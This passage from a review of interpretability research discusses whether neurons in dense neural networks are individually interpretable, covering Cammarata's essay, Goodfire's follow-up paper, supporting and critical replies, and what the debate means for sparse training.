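Draye and colleagues changed the model to explain it, so the circuits they found may not be the ones the original uses. For example, the original may have had several redundant ways to copy a letter, and fine-tuning may have kept only one. The MLPs also remain as hard to interpret as before.

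### The claim that dense neurons are already readable

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on the neurons of ordinary networks too early. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, in an early image network called InceptionV1, and now thinks that evidence was misread. One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata attributes this to a V shape they share.

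The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has several for specific kinds. If superposition were the main cause of polysemantic neurons, individual neurons in the small networks should have responded to unrelated things.

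Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures of meanings as a neuron's original meaning expanding. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

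Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and on what counts as one job. The threshold matters because the neurons of softmax linear units were least clear when weakly activated.

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the weak activations matter fairly little for ordinary text. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also passed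 harder tests. Simulating strongly active neurons from their descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating them. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its business is explaining how models work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups assessing OpenAI's models.

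### Support and objections

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support from a different test, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it would look polysemantic from its activations alone. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a program run by Anthropic, which has backed Goodfire.

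In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The most detailed objection concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families tested. For Goodfire's own model, the 92.2% figure left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, and 12%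 under a better way of choosing them.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the results depend on the text used. Because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behavior, testingthewaters asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. In the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata concedes in the same summary that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

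### What would be left for sparse training

If Goodfire is right, sparse training loses one of its two main purposes, giving neurons clear meanings. Ordinary changes to a network's design might achieve that far more efficiently. An earlier comparison points the other way, since neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' models were much easier to describe when few were active at once. But those models were tiny, and Goodfire's claims mostly concern large recent models and more thorough methods of description.

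The other purpose of weight sparsity is to leave few connections between neurons, and Goodfire's results offer no substitute for that. Even if we knew what every neuron in a dense model responds to, each one would still have thousands of connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that individual connections are also harder to describe in a dense model than in a sparse one. Tracing only the neurons that matter for one task, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement, may avoid these problems, but it explains only one behavior at a time.
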